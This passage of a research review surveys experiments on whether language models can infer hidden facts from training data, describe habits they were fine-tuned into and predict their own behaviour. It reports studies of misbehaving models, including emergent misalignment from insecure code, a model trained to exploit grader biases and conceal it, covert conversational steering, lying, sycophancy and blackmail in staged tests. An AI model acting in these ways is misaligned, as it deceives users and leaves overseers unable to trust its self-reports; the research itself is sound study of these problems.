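| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Each model was more extreme than the other on its own side, and that difference is the inferred part. But both scores rose for both models, and the right-leaning model's score on the hard-left prompts nearly tripled. Much of the change seems to be a general loss of restraint, perhaps related to what happened to Terry's models.

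It is unclear why economics worked and sport did not. Graham and colleagues also got a political shift from musical taste, which seems no closer to politics than football. But their musical answers were conversational and suggested a certain kind of person, such as a working-class conservative who likes country music, while Terry's answers were only team names. The models and training settings also differed, and settings can matter a lot. On the city and function tasks, Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B almost never showed the inference when they trained adapters on all of its layers, but often did when they trained just one. Failure under one set of settings is therefore weak evidence that the data can't produce the effect.

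### What pretraining may still have contributed

The controls rule out some shortcuts regardless of what is in GPT-3.5's pretraining data. No earlier document could have linked the invented label "City 50337" to Paris, and default answers can't explain scores above the shuffled baseline.

Existing associations are much harder to exclude in the political experiments. With just five of the training examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning shifted in the same direction as the fine-tuned model, though less far. It evidently already associated those economic views with a wider outlook, presumably because people who write about one often write about the other. Fine-tuning may only have strengthened that link. Such a link may also be false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models learn false associations in the same way as correct inferences.

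In the city task, GPT-3.5 had already learned the real distances in pretraining, along with a preference for famous places that made it mistake Ankara for Istanbul. It may therefore have done little more than match the data to a short list of candidates. Learning the functions with large constants takes slightly more than that, because x + 883 is unlikely to be on such a list, but it is still a familiar operation with a number filled in.

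Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words so that models could not know the facts from pretraining. That control would not work for City 50337, which stands for Paris, because a model can't say what people eat there without knowing about the real city. A thoroughly deleted dangerous fact would be harder to infer than Paris, because the model would have no existing candidate to match against the clues and would have to build the answer from parts.

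## Models that describe the habits they were trained into

The hidden value in a training file can also be a habit of the model itself. If the assistant in every example chooses a gamble over a sure payment, the examples share a preference for risk, and a model trained on them acquires that preference. Behavioural self-awareness is a model's ability to describe such a habit when no training text described it. The test resembles the reflection questions about hidden cities and functions, except that the model has to state a fact about its own behaviour.

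### Risky choices and insecure code

Jan Betley and co-workers introduced the idea that models can describe the habits they were trained into in *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025). According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley's team trained some models to seek risk and others to avoid it, using only examples of behaviour. The models could then report their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although the prompt didn't hint at either one. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, add that models trained to write insecure code could describe that habit.

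*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a later replication on open-weight models, shows how such a test works. A training example might offer a choice between a 50 percent chance of a large reward and a smaller certain reward, with a reply that takes the gamble. After training, the researchers ask the model "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", or ask it to rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100. They also tell the model that they have fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and ask which way that is. They ask the model trained on insecure code whether the code it writes is vulnerable.

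In a third task, a word game called Make Me Say, the model learns to steer a conversation so that the user says a secret word, such as "ring", without the model saying it or the user noticing the aim. The researchers then ask the model which of ten words it is trying to get the user to say, or ask it to name a film with the secret word in its title.

With adapters on every layer, the open models gave the right description in all of their answers about risk, in 82 percent about code, and in 72 and 68 percent for two secret words. The very pointed questions make right answers easier to give. For example, "Risk or safety?" has two possible answers, so a model could be right half the time by guessing. Each task used a different model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for risk and larger models for the others, so the lower scores on the word game could be due to the model or the task.

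### Random preferences for a hundred characters

A taste for risk is a single trait with an everyday name. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on habits that take five numbers to describe. They invented 100 decision-makers, each a familiar character with one kind of purchase or choice to make. Macbeth buys condos, for instance, and Thor buys refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as the floor area and ceiling height of a condo. Each character has five weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100, and picks the option x with the higher score

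U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight on attribute i, xᵢ is the option's value on it, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range.

In one of the researchers' examples, Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum systems. Vacuum A has 597 air watts of suction and a 45-foot hose, and vacuum B has 926 air watts and a 31-foot hose. If his weights are −80 for suction, 40 for hose length and zero for everything else, and if suction ranges from 500 to 1,000 air watts and hose length from 30 to 50 feet, vacuum A scores −80 · 0.194 + 40 · 0.75, or about 14, and vacuum B scores about −66. Bourne therefore picks the weaker vacuum, which few real buyers would do. Common sense can't predict what a character wants because the weights are random, and each is as likely to be negative as positive.

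The training file contained 50 choices for each character. The replies were just "A" or "B", and the weights appeared nowhere. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make another 50 choices per character and estimated the weights behind those choices with a logistic regression. This method looks for the numbers βᵢ that best fit

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ βᵢdᵢ)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the options on attribute i, divided by that attribute's range. The estimated weights correlated with the original ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had acquired the preferences fairly well.

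The researchers then showed the model two options and asked it to report, on a scale from −100 to 100, how heavily it weighted each attribute, without giving its decision. They asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model could not work out the weights from its earlier choices. They averaged ten reports per character and compared the averages with the weights calculated from the model's choices.

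| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on self-reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the actual weights. If the reported and actual weights followed a normal distribution around zero, GPT-4o would get the direction of a preference right about 68 percent of the time. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because estimating five weights from only 50 choices adds noise, which lowers the measured correlation.

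The reports could describe either the preference weights that generated the training file or those the model actually uses, because the two sets are so alike. A model that had stored a summary of the file ("Macbeth dislikes high ceilings") would score nearly as well as one with some access to how it makes choices.

### Training on correct self-reports

In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on one correct self-report for each of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below 0.80, the highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights.

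The improvement is hard to explain unless the information was already in the model. None of the 50 self-reports contained anything about the characters in the test, whose weights were random. Training on the reports could have taught the model to use the scale properly, or to draw on what it had learned from the choices, but it could not have supplied the answers.

The third experiment tested whether the benefit extends to preferences that fine-tuning did not create. The researchers introduced 100 new characters with new kinds of decision, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. They gave the models no examples of the characters' choices, so the models had to rely on their own ideas of what each character would want. Training on self-reports about the original characters raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to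 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

This is a large gain, but common sense can help a model here. If it chooses a cereal for Valjean by thinking about what poor Frenchmen eat, it can use the same thought to guess the weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau found in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) that open Qwen3 models also did better than chance before any training on preferences. They suspect that common sense shapes both the choices and the reports. The gain shows that the training carries over to new characters, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the result with random weights.

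The transfer was also narrow, since the question and its format stayed the same. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried something broader in *Strangers to Themselves*, fine-tuning four models on records of the models' own behaviour in various tests. The models got better at predicting their behaviour in the format they had practised, but not in other formats or for other kinds of behaviour. The fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described what they used to do.

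### When the answer is one more instance of the habit

A model that has learned to pick risky options might answer "risk" to "risk or safety?" because it is the riskier option, which would display the habit rather than describe it. More generally, training may make a meaning such as "risky" more active on every prompt, so that it affects what the model says about itself. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in their risk experiments, where fine-tuning seemed to add nearly the same steering vector regardless of the prompt.

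On this account, a model should be able to describe a habit as soon as it has acquired it. If the habit depends on a trigger, such as a rare word in the prompt, the model should be unable to describe it when asked without the trigger. A model with many habits should also confuse them.

The prediction about triggers is well supported. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites Wang and colleagues as showing that models' ability to describe their own habits is severely limited when a habit appears only in response to a narrow trigger. Simple cases such as the taste for risk may well depend on leakage.

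The attribute weights are harder to explain in this way, because one model learned 100 sets of them. A general leaning could not account for the difference between Macbeth's preferences about ceilings and Thor's about refrigerators. Leakage could still work one character at a time. Every question names the character the model should play, which is the cue for the habit, so "Macbeth" and "ceiling height" together might evoke "less". The model would still have to turn that leaning into a number on a scale it had never practised using.

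The timing is also evidence against leakage. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to accurately report the weights behind its choices. In a longer experiment on the 32-billion-parameter model, its choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, while its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned the habit long before it could describe it, and leakage doesn't obviously explain the delay.

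The models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended up with negative correlations, so they tended to report the reverse of their preferences. Atkinson and colleagues have no explanation for this, but the result does show that learning a habit doesn't automatically produce a correct description of it.

### What a model could have guessed

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people and AI. A model might therefore describe itself correctly by drawing on general information about what assistants are usually like, or what researchers tend to train into them. If so, it should give the same description with or without the fine-tuning, and models fine-tuned in opposite directions should describe themselves alike.

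Both predictions fail in the fine-tuning experiments. Betley's risk-seeking and risk-averse models reported different tendencies. In the attribute-weight experiment, reports from the original GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely correlated with the weights of the fine-tuned versions. The correlation of 0.10 for GPT-4o probably arose because fine-tuning did not completely replace its ordinary preferences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are generally sceptical in their review, *Can LLMs Introspect?*, but they call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind and agree that it rules out guessing.

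Guessing explains ordinary models' descriptions of themselves much better. Blandfort and Pawar measured nine kinds of behaviour in nine models, testing three of the models both with and without written reasoning. One test records how often a model gives up a correct exam answer in each subject when the user pushes back. The model then has to predict these rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The most capable models did not do significantly better than the small ones.

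Showing the models the exact test questions raised the average correlation between their answers and their behaviour to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the answers correlated with each model's behaviour at 0.28. The table compares the two versions.

| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 |
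| Giving up a correct answer under pushback | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Treating demographic groups differently | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Blackmail and similar acts in staged scenarios | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Misusing tools | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Breaking policy as an agent, first test | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| Breaking policy as an agent, second test | 0.22 | 0.02 |

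Asking a model about itself had a clear advantage only in the bottom two rows. These are also among the tests where models differ most from one another, so there is more for a model to know about itself. But the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour on those tests at 0.24 and 0.21, at least about as well as the model's own answers did, so there is little reason to attribute the advantage to self-knowledge.

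When asked about themselves, models denied that they would misuse tools in any situation, so their answers could not help tell risky situations from safe ones. They did distinguish between situations when asked about AI agents in general. Across the harmful behaviours, asking about the model itself lowered the predicted rate by 15 percentage points when the model had only a description to go on. A model's statement that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence, at least when its training has not pushed it hard towards a particular habit.

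### Adopting a persona

Training on risky choices might instead lead a model to play a bold character and answer questions about itself in that role. If so, its self-description should include other traits typical of that character, beyond the trained habit. The model should also describe a trained habit poorly when the habit fits no recognisable type of character.

Experiments by Vaugrante and colleagues come closest to testing this. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Such training can cause harmful behaviour far outside its subject. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves in four formats. In one format, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each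 standing for a trait. The results below are averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models' replies scored 0.07. Across all 15 models, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the self-ratings broadly rose and then fell with the behaviour. The self-ratings also went beyond the trained habit. The largest trivia model was fine-tuned on nothing worse than false answers, but it rated itself 0.56 on the scale from good to evil and 0.89 on the scale from helpful to unhelpful.

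A persona would explain this pattern, but so would a model that had become generally harmful and could recognise it. Either would produce both bad behaviour and a bad self-description, so finding the two together doesn't show which explanation is right. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the self-descriptions may be a learned behaviour. The trivia models, which were in the habit of answering questions wrongly, may also have answered "are you harmless or harmful?" wrongly. This habit can't explain the smaller shift in the code models.

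Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different contexts, but they did not test this. Their results are evidence against a single reckless persona that produces both risky choices and insecure code, because the internal changes that made a model describe one habit did little to make it describe the other.

The best evidence against the explanation that the model is adopting a familiar persona is that GPT-4o could report preferences based on random attribute weights. Someone who wants a small, low-ceilinged condo in a quiet area is not a familiar type. The evidence is imperfect because the prompt asks the model to play Macbeth and report his preferences, which it may have learned as facts about him.

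Plunkett and colleagues also raise a simpler possibility, that fine-tuning on the choices may have trained the model to give accurate reports as a side effect, without inspecting the process behind the choices. Singh and colleagues describe this as looking up a stored fact. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) gives an example of an accurate self-description that doesn't depend on looking inward, in which a model calls itself a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) because it learned to say so in training. For a self-description to count as introspection, Lindsey requires that it would change if the internal state it describes were different, which nobody can check on GPT-4o from outside.

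### Habits that models fail to mention

Models are much worse at describing their habits when the question doesn't name the habit. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models habits such as bringing up tidal pools in any context or always choosing the cheapest home. They trained adapters to make models report their habits, and also tested models without adapters for comparison. When asked general questions about unusual behaviour, the models without adapters described the habit less than 10 percent of the time. Those with 14 billion weights did no better than those with 0.6 billion.

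They also questioned a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 known habits, all of them ways to exploit biases in an automatic grader, and it disclosed two. This result is weak evidence about self-knowledge because the model's training had also taught it to conceal what it was doing.

Kutsyk and Zieliński found a similar contrast in Qwen3 14B. They asked 100 general questions about the model's behaviour, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five replies described the habit. In three versions of the model, narrow training had led to broader bad behaviour under certain conditions. For example, one had learned to add poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and it also gave dangerous advice when a prompt related to the sea. None of the three ever described its broader habit correctly.

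A fourth version had learned from ordinary, human-written answers, which only strengthened its existing tendency to answer thoroughly. It succeeded on 55 of the 100 questions. But most assistants would say they give thorough answers, and the description is flattering, so general knowledge explains this success better than self-awareness does.

Models probably score lower here than their near-perfect results on risk for several reasons. The risk questions name the trait and often list the possible answers, while a general question requires the model to work out which of its habits is relevant. Many of the habits also appear only under certain conditions, which the questions don't reproduce. Kutsyk and Zieliński think assistant training makes the task harder still, because it teaches models to answer questions about themselves with stock claims about being helpful and harmless.

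Even when a model describes a habit, the strength of the description depends on the format. The trivia models of Vaugrante and colleagues described themselves as most harmful when they had to choose between two words and least harmful when they had to give a number. Their self-ratings also overstated the effect of retraining, falling from 0.62 to 0.14 while the harmfulness of their replies fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts the worst of ten replies. The largest model's replies did become much less harmful, with their score falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The discrepancy comes from the two smaller models, which described themselves as mostly harmless again while still giving harmful replies.

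## Whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can

GPT-4o's report that its Macbeth dislikes high ceilings may only reflect something any model could have learned from the same 5,000 choices. Binder and colleagues had already designed a test meant to rule this out. They trained models to predict their own answers, trained other models to predict those same answers, and compared their accuracy.

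### Knowledge that is not in the training data

In *Looking Inward*, a model's knowledge of itself counts as introspection if the training data doesn't contain it and nobody could work it out from that data. More exactly, a model M1 reports a fact F by introspection if

1. M1 states F correctly when asked, and
2. a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not.

The second condition excludes much of what chatbots say about themselves. GPT-4o can say that OpenAI made it, but any model trained on the same text could say that OpenAI made GPT-4o. The condition also excludes the inferences in *Connecting the Dots*, since a second model trained on the distances from City 50337 could also identify the city as Paris. The attribute weights that GPT-4o reported for Macbeth probably fail the condition too, because the file of choices determines them and, as Singh and colleagues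 point out, anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate them.

The definition rules out one source for F but doesn't otherwise specify how M1 arrives at it. The claim is narrower than the word "introspection" suggests, since Binder and colleagues say they study only access to facts about oneself, and human introspection covers much more, including awareness of emotions.

Nobody outside OpenAI can give a second model GPT-4o's training data, so the experiment instead gives M2 thousands of examples of how M1 behaves. This is a reasonable substitute, but M2 might still fail because it lacks something M1 learned in pretraining. M1's advantage would then not count as introspection under the definition.

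### Forecasting the second letter of an answer

Suppose a prompt lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks for another country, and the model answers "Honduras". In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the same prompt and ask the model what the second character of its answer would be. The correct forecast is "o", but it would be "e" if the model were inclined to say "Kenya". The right answer depends on what this particular model would say, so knowing geography isn't enough to predict it.

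The model has to give the letter immediately, because if it could write "Honduras" first, the question would only test spelling. Other questions are about other properties of the answer, such as whether it would favour wealth.

To make the training data, the researchers ran each model on ordinary prompts, recorded the relevant property of its answer, and paired that property with the question about the hypothetical answer. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such examples and tested it on sets of questions left out of training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

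That rise alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because training may have taught GPT-4o what form the answer should take, or which letters often come second. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four open models, a model would have scored between 38 and 43 percent by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. Testing for self-knowledge requires comparing GPT-4o with another model given the same examples.

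### Swapping predictor and target

In cross-prediction, M2 trains on the same questions as M1, with M1's behaviour as the correct answers. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o is generally the stronger model, yet it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Testing both directions also deals with two dull explanations, that one model is a better forecaster or that one is easier to forecast. Suppose each accuracy is the sum of the predictor's skill, the target's predictability, and a bonus s that applies only when the two are the same model. Adding the two self-predictions and subtracting the two cross-predictions cancels skill and predictability, which leaves

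s = ½ · [(48.5 + 49.4) − (31.8 + 36.6)] ≈ 14.8 percentage points.

The additive model is crude, but under it, skill and predictability alone could not produce a bonus of that size. GPT-4 also showed an advantage, while the evidence from GPT-3.5 was weak.

Binder and colleagues varied the amount of training data to test whether the second model just needed more examples, and found that cross-prediction accuracy levelled off at 35.2 percent. More data of the same kind therefore seems unlikely to close the gap. But fine-tuning may be a poor way to teach one model how another behaves, however many examples it uses. Blandfort and Pawar regard a model trained to imitate another from a finite dataset as a fairly weak control, and prefer to compare a model's self-description with the measured behaviour of many other models.

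The researchers also checked calibration. If a model answers "Honduras" 70 percent of the time and "Kenya" 30 percent of the time, then when asked for the second letter of its answer, it should give "o" a probability of 0.7 and "e" a probability of 0.3. This is a more demanding test than naming the most likely letter, because it also requires estimating how often the model would give other answers. Before training, the forecasts missed the actual frequencies by 23.0 percentage points on average. Self-prediction training reduced this error to 8.7 points, while a cross-trained model was still off by 21.3.

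### Forecasts after the behaviour changes

A model trained to predict its own behaviour might have memorised a description of itself, for instance that it tends to name countries in Latin America. To test this, Binder and colleagues took such a model and fine-tuned it again on ordinary prompts with new answers. The new training data changed the model's behaviour but contained no questions about how it would answer a prompt. If the model were relying on a memorised description, it should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

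The model's forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time, so at least some of them followed the change without training to do so. Some forecasts would match either set of answers by chance, since a guess at a common letter is often right.

The test is good evidence that the model does not rely on a fixed self-description. It is weaker evidence of introspection as defined above, because the model was trained on the new answers. Another model could have read those answers and inferred how the fine-tuned model now behaves.

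### Working out the answer silently

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. On this hypothesis, the quoted prompt triggers much the same computation as the real one, so the model's internal activity favours "Honduras". Later layers then extract the second letter, and the model outputs "o" without having written the country's name.

This makes the forecast a two-hop question, in which the model first arrives at the answer it is inclined to give and then uses that answer's spelling. Spelling is very familiar from pretraining, which should make the two hops easier to join, as with Nadia's favourite programming language. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect an answer the model already forms to a question about it, which would explain why training on some questions helped with others. Simulation would also explain why forecasts change when the model's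 behaviour changes, since a simulation runs on the current weights.

The hypothesis also helps explain why self-prediction training failed for properties of long outputs. The ending of a story, unlike the second letter of "Honduras", depends on every sentence before it, and a model can't run the hundreds of forward passes needed to write those sentences inside a single forward pass.

A second failure concerned sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that agree with the user. In this task, a model has to say whether an opinion in the prompt affects its answer. The scores Binder and colleagues compared differed by at most two percentage points and showed no benefit from privileged access. To answer by simulating itself, a model would have to produce answers with and without the opinion and compare them, which is presumably too much for one forward pass.

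Training also did not clearly improve results on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves. Simulating an answer to some other prompt doesn't help with many of its questions, such as what kind of system the model is. But the dataset's creators had also asked models which of two equally suitable rules they would follow in a given scenario, and according to Lindsey, every model they tested did only marginally better than chance. Self-simulation seems like it could answer that question, so the ability to self-simulate seems either to need specific training or to be quite limited.

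Self-simulation fits the pattern of successes and failures, but it remains a guess because Binder and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4o's activations for an intermediate representation of "Honduras".

### Similarity as a rival explanation

Llama might predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does simply because the two models are very different, having been trained by different companies on different data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) develop this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Any model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so we should expect it to have some advantage in predicting itself. An advantage beyond what similarity explains would be evidence of introspection, and this is easiest to look for when the two models are nearly identical.

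They tested 21 open-weight models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, including pairs that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. In the first experiment, each model compared two sentences, S₁ and S₂, only one of which was grammatical. The researchers measured the model's preference directly as

Direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it leaned towards each reply. For every pair of models A and B, they then calculated how well A's replies correlated with B's direct preferences. A second experiment did the same for the choice between two possible next words, in normal text and in text made of nonsense or random words.

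The more similar two models were, the better they predicted each other. But once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's replies matched its own preferences no better than they matched other models' preferences. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's replies and its own preferences never exceeded 0.25.

The objection is stronger than the experiment, because a model can answer "Which sentence is better English?" from what it has read about grammar, without using its own probabilities. The models also hadn't been trained to predict their own behaviour, which Binder and colleagues had found was necessary for a clear result. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently, but they had to leave them out because most companies don't release the probabilities that the method requires.

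*Looking Inward* does not control for similarity. The changed-behaviour test comes closest, since the model is almost the same before and after the second round of training, and the later version's forecasts fitted its own behaviour better than the earlier version's. But similarity could also explain that result, because the forecasting model is identical to the later version and only nearly identical to the earlier one. A better test would take two nearly identical models, like those in the grammar experiment, and train both to predict one of them. If the other model predicted it as well as it predicted itself, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage.

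That outcome wouldn't refute self-simulation, because a twin could work out what it would say itself, predict the same answer from the other model, and usually be right. Similarity and self-simulation may be largely the same explanation, in which a model uses its own inclinations to predict behaviour, most reliably when the target is itself. Lindsey takes a similar view, accepting that models are better at modelling themselves and attributing this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned, but he doesn't think the results show any explicit awareness of their own processing.

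### Later tests of privileged access

Other researchers have since compared insider and outsider models on different tasks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own internal features, or the effects of altering their activity or input, did better than other models trained to explain the same things, including more capable ones. It also reports that explanations are more accurate when the explaining model is more similar to its target, as would be expected from the grammar study. Singh and colleagues give this advantage little weight, pointing out that a model already works in its own internal format, while an outsider has to learn to translate it.

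*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own behaviour with explanations from models in other families, which had seen only the inputs and outputs. The self-explanations were more useful for predicting what the model would do next, even when the outside explainers were stronger. Some models might have benefited from their written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had an advantage.

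Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They used an automated investigator to find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and test what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters a and b. From thousands of such tests, they made yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on questions about itself and on questions about the other model. Each answered questions about the other model as well as that model did.

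This result is limited evidence against Binder and colleagues' claim. The models have only 8 billion weights, and the questions often concern long replies to edited prompts, which should be hard to predict by self-simulation. The outside model also saw the target's original reply, which gave it much more information than GPT-4o had when predicting the second letters of Llama's replies. The result does show that training a model to predict itself can work well without any privileged access, so an improvement after training is not evidence of introspection.

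### Privileged compared with whom

*Looking Inward* compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of one other model. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter comparison. They define introspection as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly say that they have a fever, but anyone else could have learned this in the same way.

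One set of experiments tested whether language models can report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then said whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the setting, all four nearly always said "high" after being asked for a crazy sentence and "low" after being asked for a factual one. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they were no more accurate about their own sentences than about those of other models.

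By this stricter definition, forecasting a second letter seems to fail as well. Anyone can find the second letter of GPT-4o's answer by sending it the prompt. For a one-word answer, that takes about as much computation as asking for the forecast, and it is far more reliable than a forecast that is right 49.4 percent of the time. Oddly, Song and colleagues don't draw this conclusion and instead cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged self-access. Comparing the computation required shows whether asking the model for a forecast is useful, while comparing its forecasts with another model's shows whether it has information that the other model lacks.

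Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but think introspection requires more. They compare the difference to one in programming, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory and a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values. A model uses its internal activity to judge whether a film review is positive, and this isn't normally called introspection. Working out the second letter of its own half-formed answer may be the same sort of operation. To show introspection, a study would need evidence that the model represents its own state *as* its own state, which the accuracy of its predictions can't provide.

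A commenter on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, raised a related worry that a match between forecast and behaviour might be mere consistency. One reply agreed but argued that consistency can still be informative. If a model's forecasts show that it would choose the wealthier option across many scenarios, they provide true information about its policy, and a model that could reason about its own forecasts might learn the same thing. This seems right in principle, but it depends on the model being able to infer general tendencies from single answers.

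*Looking Inward* shows only that, after training, GPT-4o and Llama 70B had usable information about their next short answer that the other model did not gain from 30,000 examples. The experiments do not show whether a sufficiently similar model would also have had this information, and they give no reason to think that either model observes its own thinking.

### From one answer to a general tendency

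Blandfort and Pawar tested whether forecasting single answers helps a model describe its tendencies. They gave four open models 30,000 examples in the style of *Looking Inward*, then measured both abilities. The last column gives the average correlation, across several tests, between how the model said it behaves in different situations and how it actually behaved.

| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Correlation for general tendencies |
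|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The gains in predicting single answers show that the training works on newer models, but the baseline is each model's own performance before training, not another model's. The gains in describing general tendencies are close to zero. Showing the models the test questions and asking how often they would behave in a certain way made little difference.

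One apparent exception was a test of whether decisions vary with a person's demographic group. Llama's self-description improved on this test after the training, but predictions based only on how other models behave improved by about as much, because the training had made Llama's behaviour more typical. The same effect could inflate the scores of any self-prediction experiment that measures only the improvement after fine-tuning.

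Blandfort and Pawar's explanation, which they call a hypothesis, builds on self-simulation. On this account, the forward pass that produces an answer already represents the answer's second letter, so fine-tuning only has to connect that representation to an output. How often a model gives in to pushback from users depends on its behaviour across thousands of possible conversations, and no single forward pass contains that rate. Fine-tuning can therefore only store the rate as a separate fact, which won't carry over to other habits and goes out of date when the behaviour changes.

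The explanation fits the delay that Atkinson and colleagues saw in Qwen3 between acquiring preferences and reporting them. It is less clearly right about a taste for risk, which a model may be able to infer from its reaction to a single question. To test their explanation, Blandfort and Pawar suggest showing a model all the questions from a test and asking it to predict its overall rate, then asking it for a forecast on each question separately and averaging the forecasts. If models can simulate single answers but can't add them up, the average should be more accurate than the overall prediction.

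## What open-weight models reveal about the internal mechanism

Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4o's internals to see whether a self-description comes from simulation, a stored fact or just a bias towards a particular word. So researchers have trained open-weight models in a similar way and examined those.

### Adding a vector to an activation

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activation while the model runs.

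Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (1, 0.5, −0.5), and the model chooses between the answers "risk" and "safety" by computing the score −h₁ + h₂ + h₃. The score is −1, which gives a 27 percent chance of "risk". Adding the vector v = (0, 2, 1) changes the activation to (1, 2.5, 0.5), which raises the score to 2 and the chance to 88 percent. Another prompt might produce the activation (2, 0.5, −0.5), with a score of −2 and a 12 percent chance. Adding the same vector also raises this score by 3, to 1, which gives a 73 percent chance. In a real model, later layers process the activation further, so the same vector can change the score by different amounts on different prompts.

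A LoRA adapter is more flexible. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a fixed matrix of weights W, the adapter changes the output to

h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx.

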